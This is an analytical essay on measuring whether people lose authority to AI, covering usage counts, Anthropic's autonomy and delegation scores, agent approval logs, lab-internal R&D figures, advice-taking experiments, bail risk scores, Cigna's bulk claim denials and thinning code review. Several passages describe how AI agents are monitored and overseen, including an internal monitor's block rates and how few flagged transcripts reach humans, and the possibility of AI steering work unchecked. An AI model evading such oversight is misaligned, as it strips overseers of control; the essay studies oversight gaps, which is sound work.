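Even an accurate figure for decisions changed would not show whether people had lost anything important. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment fail to distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Its main example is programming. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would welcome how much valuable work the AI was doing for them.

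Many of the choices in a program hardly matter to the person who wants it. An AI system that writes a booking system for a clinic picks thousands of names and structures that the programmer would have picked differently. If each pick counted as a decision, a high share of the decisions would have changed. But the programmer can still decide what the booking system should do, test it and throw it away if it fails. Programmers stopped choosing most machine instructions decades ago, when compilers took over that work, and few would call it a loss of power.

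AI use in coding could also be 100% in a team whose situation is much worse. The team might accept a design that the AI proposed, release code that none of its members understand, and be unable to repair that code when it fails.

To tell such cases apart, the post suggests looking at how well people can predict important features of a system's behaviour, since they may be more disempowered if they are less able to do so. An artist is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting current AI systems for images is more like curating. In the clinic, the test would be whether the programmer can say what the booking system will do when two patients request the same slot.

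The post also warns against equating power with the number of things a person could bring about. Someone given a remote control for the universe, but no explanation of its buttons, would not be particularly empowered. A reader similarly replied that a programming language that manipulates sound waves directly can produce any sound, yet does not empower a composer in the way a piano does.

The post proposes supplementing adoption metrics with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector, their reports of feeling disempowered, and tests of whether they rubber-stamp the AI's decisions.

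The coding example shows that full adoption and human control can coexist, so a usage count alone cannot establish that humans have lost authority. It does not show that working programmers have in fact kept control. The example also concerns only individuals. Each programmer might control her own project while her employer becomes unable to maintain its software without one AI supplier.

### The case for usage counts

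AI can change a decision only if somebody consults it, so the share of decisions in which AI is consulted is an upper limit on the share it has changed. If an immigration office consults AI on 2% of its cases, AI has not taken over the office's decisions, and this is clear without measuring disagreement or reliance. An auditor looking for offices where AI changes more than 10% of decisions can skip every office that consults it on less than 10%.

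A usage count sets a ceiling on the share of decisions changed by AI only if it measures a share of decisions. If a town has ten lenders and only the largest uses AI, the adoption rate is 10%, but if that lender makes 70% of the town's loans, AI could have changed up to 70% of them. The count must also be complete, and it is not if employees consult chatbots through private accounts their employer cannot see. Finally, AI must influence decisions only through recorded use. This condition often fails, for example when a manager applies a rule she read in an AI-written report.

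Counts are also easy to collect regularly. The Census Bureau publishes a new adoption rate every two weeks, whereas a study in which staff record their own judgement before seeing the AI's could take months and cover a single workplace. An insurer might combine the two kinds of evidence by measuring rates of disagreement and reliance once a year on a sample of claims and applying them to monthly usage figures. This would give reasonable estimates as long as the two rates changed slowly and the usage figures kept the same definition. The definition used in the Census series has changed twice because of changes in wording.

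The most ambitious defence of usage counts is that they give early warning. People usually consult AI before they rely on it, and by the time a loss of authority is obvious, it may be hard to undo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces, decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. It suggests that once the concept of gradual disempowerment is clearer, longitudinal studies or methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect the process before its worst effects occur. Such methods need data collected over time, and usage counts are among the few relevant series that already exist.

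The East office is a less damaging counterexample to this defence than it first appears. If an office only adds trivial uses to its existing ones, the average disagreement rate falls but the share of decisions that AI changes does not. Had the East office kept its original uses unchanged and extended AI to another 40% of its decisions, in all of which staff agreed with it, usage would have risen to 60% and the disagreement rate would have dropped to 10%, but AI would still have changed 4.8% of decisions. For the share to fall to 3%, something must also have changed in the original uses. Rising usage therefore means that AI changes at least as many decisions as before, unless there is reason to think that people now disagree with AI less, or resist it more, in the work where they already used it.

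An early-warning sign needs a track record, and usage counts have none for predicting shifts in decision authority. Economists can check whether new building permits predict construction because they have long records of both. There is no comparable record of how authority has moved between people and AI.

Some evidence from the content of usage records suggests that problematic reliance on AI has grown. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates conversations on Claude.ai for their potential to disempower the user. On its reliance scale, the lowest level describes someone who uses AI as one tool among many, and a moderate level describes someone who has difficulty functioning without it. Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the research, reports that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing. Because this is a rate, growth in the number of conversations would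 not by itself raise it.

The increase is roughly what someone who treats usage as an early warning would expect, though a change in the kinds of people who use Claude might also explain it. The ratings concern potential harm to individual users, not who decides in a firm or a ministry. User satisfaction would probably be a poor alternative warning sign. Anthropic found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the output.

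Sometimes usage rises after authority shifts. If a lender's board votes in March to let software reject applicants without human review, the board delegates those decisions that day, but the count of automated rejections doesn't start to climb until April.

Usage also cannot rise once staff consult AI on every claim, but their reliance rate could still go from 20% to 90%. If the disagreement rate stayed the same, AI would then change four and a half times as many decisions while usage stayed at 100%.

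## What autonomy and delegation scores add to the counts

Logs of AI use record how people used AI as well as whether they used it. A transcript shows whether the user gave a single instruction or went back and forth with the AI for an hour. The log of an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files or sending messages, may also show which actions the user approved beforehand. Anthropic has used these records to score how much people delegate to Claude, and in September 2026 it published a similar score for its own research.

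Autonomy and delegation scores come closer than task shares to measuring who decides, but they mostly measure latitude, or how much the AI decides between one human message and the next. A person can give an AI system a lot of latitude and still keep full authority over the result.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic has Claude sort conversations into five modes by the form of the exchange. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user gives Claude a task and then sends corrections, such as "make it more casual". The other three count as augmentation: the user works with Claude over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or asks for feedback on their own work.

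The shares on Claude.ai moved a good deal during 2025:

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The August figures for augmentation and automation are the November figures minus the changes that Anthropic reported. The remaining conversations fit none of the five modes. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) gives the first split between augmentation and automation as 57% to 43%, presumably because that version excluded the remainder. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the differences between fully delegating a task and going back and forth with the model were still "subtle and emerging".

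Directive use of Claude rose by 12 points in the seven months to August, which suggested that people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks, then fell by 7 points by November. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation and that the August figure overstated its speed. That may be right, but the score is unlikely to measure who holds authority in firms and ministries, because organisations seldom hand over the right to decide and take it back within a quarter.

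Anthropic made other changes between the samples. It switched the model that does the sorting from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, although it says such switches tend to have modest effects. It also added persistent memory and file creation to Claude.ai, which it thinks may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

The figures could also change because people move their work to another tool. Suppose 390 out of 1,000 chat conversations are directive, and programmers then move 100 of those directive conversations to a separate coding tool. The directive share in chat falls from 39% to 32% (290 out of 900), although nobody delegates less. Some coding work did leave Claude.ai during 2025, but that cannot fully explain the shift back towards augmentation, which appeared across many kinds of occupation.

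In the next sample, from one week in February 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen slightly further on Claude.ai and that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. Coursework had dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. School calendars can therefore affect the mix of conversations used to calculate the augmentation and automation shares. In the same sample, however, another Anthropic measure suggested that users were leaving more of the decisions to Claude.

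### The autonomy score

Anthropic introduced the autonomy score in its January 2026 report. Claude reads a transcript and rates how far the user delegated decision-making to the assistant, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The score differs from the automation label because a user can hand over a whole task that leaves little to decide. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but requires little decision-making from Claude.

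The two measures can rank the same products in opposite orders. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of conversations on Claude.ai, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. A business can automate a job completely while leaving Claude very little discretion, for example by having it sort thousands of incoming emails into six folders. A claim of "rising delegation" based on the Economic Index is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies the measure.

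To check the score, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that it had permission to read. It describes the results as directionally accurate, so they are better for comparing groups than for judging a single conversation. The score also does not reflect what is at stake. Software development and managing everyday life both averaged about 3.5, close to the average for all conversations.

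In June 2026, Anthropic used the autonomy score to compare Claude Code, its coding agent, with chat, where the figures also include Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic sorted sessions by what Claude produced, and Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. Across all sessions, the average score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About a third of that gap arose because people used the two products to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks.

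Blog posts and articles are the clearest case. People asked for much the same things in both products, but the median chat that produced a post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Model choice does not explain this kind of difference. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet model.

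This is useful evidence that a product's design affects how much people leave to the AI. It is weaker evidence about who decides what a company publishes, since the transcript does not show whether an editor later rewrote the draft. A single prompt can also involve more human direction than it seems to, because Claude Code can load project files at the start of a session, and these might include a detailed style guide.

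An average also doesn't show how a difference is spread across sessions, which matters to anyone worried about a loss of control. A difference of 0.37 points could mean that 37 sessions in every 100 scored one point higher, or that about nine in every 100 went from no autonomy to extreme autonomy while the rest stayed the same.

### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic has also tried to count decisions directly. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

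On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This somewhat supports the view that people can leave nearly all the coding to AI and still control what matters to them, as the programmer did with the clinic's booking system.

The study also suggests that users can give Claude more latitude without losing control. Each prompt typically led to about five actions by Claude when users showed little knowledge of the subject, and about 12 when they showed expert knowledge. Claude also wrote around five times as much for the experts, and their sessions succeeded more often. At least some of the extra latitude therefore came from people who knew how to direct the work and were well placed to notice if it went wrong.

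Even so, the two shares don't weigh decisions by their consequences, so making 70% of the planning decisions is not the same as having 70% of the control. An execution decision can be the one that matters most, for example if Claude stores the clinic's patient records without encryption. It is also unclear how much of the planning users did themselves. In another Anthropic study, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. A classifier could reasonably credit that decision to the user, who picked an option, although Claude had drawn up the list.

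Like a task label, the classifier's output does not show whether the user had the right to make the decision. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot see real-world outcomes, including whether anyone used the code.

### Approvals, interruptions and humans in the loop

The list of reasons for stopping comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through other software, such as running code or sending a message. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same session, so it judged each call in isolation.

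By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. This rise does not by itself show that users gave up oversight, because experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

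This reading is plausible, and it shows how misleading the auto-approval figure would be alone, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. They are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. Someone who uses a tool that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

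In the February 2026 sample, chat users who had signed up to Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give directive instructions and more likely to work on something over several rounds. Experience with AI therefore does not seem to lead people to hand over more in every setting.

Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than overriding it. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. The log does not record how often they disagreed with something Claude did but let it pass, which a reliance rate would require.

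A user who switches on auto-approval exercises authority by approving a whole class of actions in advance, much as a lender's board does when it approves a cut-off score. How much authority this gives the agent depends on what happens after the session, which the auto-approval rate does not measure. In many software teams, the agent changes a copy of the code, and a colleague must approve the changes before they reach customers. In others, the same setting lets the agent change the live product.

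Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers Claude's stops an important kind of oversight, and they probably prevent mistakes. They also mean that some matters reach a human only if Claude judges that they should. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

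Anthropic reports that 73% of tool calls on its API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified each call from its context, and Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. When Anthropic staff checked samples by hand, the calls Claude had labelled as having no human involvement nearly always had none, but so did some of the calls it had labelled as having a human involved. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing anything, for example when software uses Claude to moderate users' messages.

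The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Claude can detect from the call. A company's staff may review an agent's output later, in software that Anthropic never sees. So the share of actions that a human reviews before they take effect could be lower than 73%, because Claude makes mistakes, or higher, because Claude cannot detect those later reviews. The study does not show which error is larger.

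A share of tool calls also can't be read as a share of decisions, because some jobs take far more calls than others. Suppose a firm's coding agent makes 190 tool calls while a programmer watches, and its lending agent turns down ten applicants, using one call for each, while nobody watches. A human is in the loop for 95% of the calls but none of the lending decisions. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and the company warns that its method overrepresents work with long chains of calls.

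Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require this, so long as people can intervene when it matters. That standard is sensible, but the logs mostly record when people did intervene. They are poor evidence of whether someone who didn't intervene understood what the agent was doing and could have stopped it in time.

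The study also rates each tool call for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, and trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7. Both had low risk scores, at 1.7 and 2.2. Anthropic says it cannot determine whether the trades were executed. Claude may have been spending a customer's savings with no one checking, or the trades may have been simulations that gave it no power over anyone's money.

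### Laboratories' measures of their own work

AI companies can see much more of what happens inside their own offices, so their internal figures should be a better guide to who decides. The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. On an earnings call in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

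A change enters the shared code when it is merged, so this figure, unlike a task share, covers only work that a person or a system accepted. It therefore leaves out rejected changes. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes of equal size in a week, 800 of them by Claude. Its engineers may have rejected another 800 changes from Claude that week, or none. Claude's share is 80% either way, although the engineers exercise much more control in the first case.

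The share of code that AI writes does not even reliably measure how much AI contributes. According to an October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers whose AI wrote 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

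Anthropic says its engineers direct and review the code that Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, so AI helps check the work as well as do it. The share of code Claude writes does not measure how carefully people can review that much code.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Fewer mistakes would mean less to correct, but the success rate itself depends on corrections, because a session counts as a success if a Claude judge decides that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing any. If an engineer stopped looking for mistakes, they would make fewer corrections, and some of the sessions with undetected mistakes would probably count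 as successes.

Anthropic published its most ambitious measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper aims to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. The headline result was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

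"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

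The leader of a research project normally chooses its aims and can tell others what to do. Claude does neither at AL4, where a person still sets the task. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AI identifies the problem and works out what needs doing without human involvement only at AL5. Yet Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* opened by saying Claude was "now directing" more than a quarter of the company's research and development, which suggests a transfer of authority that the definition of AL4 does not include.

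Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The records may also bias the ratings, because people tend to discuss work on Slack while they are doing it but may not record a brief approval given in a meeting. A model could then conclude that no human made a decision when the decision went unrecorded, or count a polite "looks good" as supervision.

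The definition includes human supervision but does not specify who must approve the result. A researcher who reruns Claude's experiment before trusting it and one who glances at the final chart could both be supervising, and the index does not distinguish them. It also does not show who may start an expensive training run or release a model, the decisions in AI development where authority matters most.

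The oversight figures Anthropic published alongside the index give a better idea of what humans actually look at. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked all of their actions before execution. The agents made over a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human.

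The figure of 50 human reviews a week covers only Anthropic's two systems for detecting dangerous or suspicious behaviour, and engineers review code separately. In this kind of oversight, software makes nearly all of the individual decisions, and humans keep control mainly by setting the rules for what it blocks and what it sends to them. Their authority depends on whether those rules are good and whether people can change them, and the 26% figure does not measure either.

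Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

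This makes it less likely that Claude is quietly steering the company's research. However, readers can't check much of this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was also measuring speed, and a laboratory could double its pace whether its researchers made every important decision or approved whatever their agents proposed.

### From a session to an organisation

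Claude can have little latitude in a task and still have authority over the outcome. Suppose a lender sends Claude an applicant's figures and a written rule through the API and asks for one word, "approve" or "refuse". Software then sends the answer to the applicant. The autonomy score would be low, because Claude only applies explicit instructions. But nobody else looks at the application, so if Claude misreads a figure, the applicant can be wrongly refused a loan.

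Suppose the credit manager at the building-supplies wholesaler gives a Claude agent a single prompt to review all 200 customers and propose new credit limits. The agent works for 40 minutes and decides which payment records matter and how much. Its autonomy score would be high. The finance director then spends two days on the proposals and changes 60 of them. Claude has far less control over the outcomes here than it had at the lender, even though it has far more latitude in how it does the work.

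In the lender's case, people still hold authority over the rule. The log contains the rule's text, but it doesn't show who approved it, whether that person could explain it, or whether they would notice if it started to go wrong. In the wholesaler's case, the log ends before the director opens the file.

The scores are still useful because more latitude makes it harder for a supervisor to find out what she is approving, which tends to move real authority to whoever did the work. A user who goes through 13 rounds on a blog post has seen it take shape and knows roughly what is in it, while a user who gets a finished article from one prompt must do all her checking at the end, if she does any. A rising autonomy score is therefore a reason to look at what happens to the output afterwards.

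Anthropic would struggle to do this for its customers because it cannot reliably connect one API request to the next, let alone to a loan or a credit limit. The wholesaler has the agent's 200 proposals and the 200 limits in its ledger, so it could make a start in an afternoon by counting how many the director changed.

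## How people act on what the AI tells them

If the building-supplies wholesaler compares its agent's 200 proposed credit limits with the ledger, it may find that the finance director changed 60 of them. He clearly used his authority on those 60. The other 140 are harder to interpret, because he may have studied a file and arrived at the agent's figure himself, accepted small limits because the agent had a good record on small accounts, or signed the last 50 without opening them because it was late.

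### Agreement, deference and rubber-stamping

In the term "reliance rate", relying on an AI system's output means following it against one's own judgement. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without checking it closely enough to find a reason to reject it.

Agreement with an AI's output is justified when the person has checked it against the case and could defend it without mentioning the AI. A person defers when they accept the output because the AI produced it.

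Deference can be sensible. Doctors don't repeat a laboratory's blood tests before they prescribe. If the agent's proposals for accounts under $5,000 have been reliable for two years, the director would waste his time by reworking them. He keeps his authority over those accounts as long as he checks the bad debts now and then and could take the work back. A director who doesn't know how often the agent is wrong may sign the same limits but have much less control over them, and the difference may not show until the agent makes a serious mistake.

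### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them some advice and then let them revise. They calculate the weight of advice as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A credit manager had $50,000 in mind, saw Claude's suggestion of $35,000 and settled on $40,000. She moved $10,000 of the $15,000 between her first figure and Claude's, so her weight of advice is 0.67. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it.

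A high weight can be reasonable. If the manager and Claude are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the midpoint of their two figures will on average be closer to the truth than either figure alone, so a weight of 0.5 would be about right. If Claude has noticed late payments that she missed, a weight of 1 could be right.

The measure is unreliable when the person's first figure is close to the AI's. If the manager had started at $36,000 and ended at $40,000 after rereading the file, her weight of advice would be −4, although she may have ignored Claude's $35,000. The measure is undefined if her first figure is the same as Claude's. Averages can also mislead. A mean of 0.5 could come from a staff who all move halfway to the AI's figure, or from one where half always adopt it and half always keep their own.

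It also requires an initial estimate, which offices seldom record and which some people don't have. Someone with no opinion about a case can normally say so and pass it to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to say they don't know once they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate.

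### Deference to wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They used versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

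In the first of three experiments, 359 people each solved seven problems in a laboratory. A third worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT in the same window but didn't have to. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

Participants opened the AI chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

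Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking the problem through. They count it as surrender whenever a participant followed a wrong answer from the AI, but some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

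The 79.8% figure also overstates how often the AI changed somebody's answer. Many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, since those working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. It was 14.3 points across all the problems where the AI was wrong, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those. If the AI affected only the answers given after opening the chat, accuracy on those must have fallen by about 27 points. If these participants would otherwise have been right about 46% of the time, like the people working alone, the AI reduced their correct answers by nearly three fifths. This estimate is rough, but it still suggests a high reliance rate.

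In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy on problems without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it made little difference to how often participants followed the AI's wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% without the limit).

The third experiment had the most encouraging result for human supervision of AI. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. So they were better at telling when the AI was wrong, not just more suspicious of it, although they still followed most of its wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it does not show which of them helped. Employers can easily pay for accuracy,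 but they can't always give prompt feedback. The credit manager, for example, has to wait months to learn whether a customer will default.

These results come from short, low-stakes puzzles, solved by people with no professional duty to get the answer right. The 80% figure may not apply to loan officers or judges, and what judges have actually done is a better guide.

### Judges with risk scores

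American courts have used risk scores for decades, so they are one of the few places where researchers can compare a recommendation with what an official decided. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The score it introduced in March 2011 ran from 0 to 24 and predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* lists scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

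In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score. It recommended that they not set money bail (a sum a defendant must post to leave jail) for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could still do so.

Judges often used that right. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined Kentucky's law and a similar reform of sentencing in Virginia. Both states' tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges also varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Stevenson's study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that bail practice changed after the law took effect, but that judges then drifted back towards their old habits.

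A usage count for either state would have shown that courts across the state were using risk scores, but it would not have distinguished a judge who followed nearly every recommendation from one in the same courthouse who followed few.

A count of AI usage would also have missed what changed in Kentucky in June 2011. Judges had a risk score for each defendant both before and after that month's law, but the law added a recommendation of leniency for defendants who scored below high risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Unlike some trials of advice in court, Kentucky did not assign recommendations at random, so she compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the law.

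Some judges may have ignored the scores until the law required them to look, so Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. She concluded that the recommendation itself raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. For example, if judges had been lenient with 50 out of 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 65 to 70 and would go against the recommendation by setting money bail for the other 30 to 35.

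This is compatible with the brief's finding of almost no effect, because Albright counted decisions not to set money bail, while the brief counted people behind bars. A defendant who would have paid a small bail within the hour goes home whether or not bail is set. The recommendation could therefore change many decisions and still have little effect on how many people the state locked up, which was what the reformers cared about.

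Albright argues that the recommendation worked by reducing the blame judges could expect if they released someone who then committed a crime. If the judge had followed the recommendation, some of that blame would shift to its designers. Her evidence includes defendants on minor charges with no risk factors. The score could give judges almost no new information about these defendants, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

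If she is right, some authority moved in Kentucky, but it is hard to argue that it moved to an algorithm, because the same arithmetic produced the scores before and after the law. The people who wrote the recommendation into law and chose a cut-off of 14 gained influence.

According to a presentation by Albright, the judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. An average override rate would not show this disparity or which defendants the overrides harmed.

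### Cigna's bulk denials

The Kentucky judges could easily ignore the recommendation they received. A case from American health insurance is close to the opposite extreme. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, March 2023) describes a system called PxDx that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the insurer Cigna would pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed off the denials in batches, mostly without opening the patients' files.

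Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A doctor had the final say on every denial, so all of them would have counted as decisions with a human in the loop.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody went without care because of the reviews, since they took place after treatment. Patients could also appeal, though according to ProPublica the company expected only about 5% to do so. Cigna's description of the software may well be accurate, but it does not address the complaint about the signatures. A doctor cannot exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, whether a simple list or an advanced AI model prepared the denial, so the people who wrote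 the list in effect decided these claims.

Patients sued Cigna in California that July. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including claims about whether their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids insurers to let AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Cigna's doctors already had licences, so the requirement to consider the individual patient matters more here than the requirement to hold a licence.

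### Code review after a doubling of output

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checked what. A programmer who wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before anybody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI.

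The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

The usual signs of quality barely moved. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. A manager who saw only these figures might conclude that people were controlling AI's work just as well as they had controlled their own. The review records suggest otherwise:

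| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because, for every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, it produced about 310 by April 2026. If the "before" shares applied in early 2025, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, while the number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to 65. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and most of the extra ones were approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

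A steady merge rate cannot show whether the reviewers kept control, because it depends on their own standards. If they approve everything they lack time to read, the rate will stay high. Reverted changes are better evidence, since careless approval should let through more faulty changes that people later have to revert. But people revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

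An approval without comments is also ambiguous, because an experienced reviewer may read a tidy 40-line change, find nothing wrong and approve it. Late in the period, the company chose to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate delegation by people who could reverse it. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that people were about as likely to review those labelled as AI-written as the others and wrote about 9% more comments on them. Human review thinned across all the code, probably because reviewers had run out of time.

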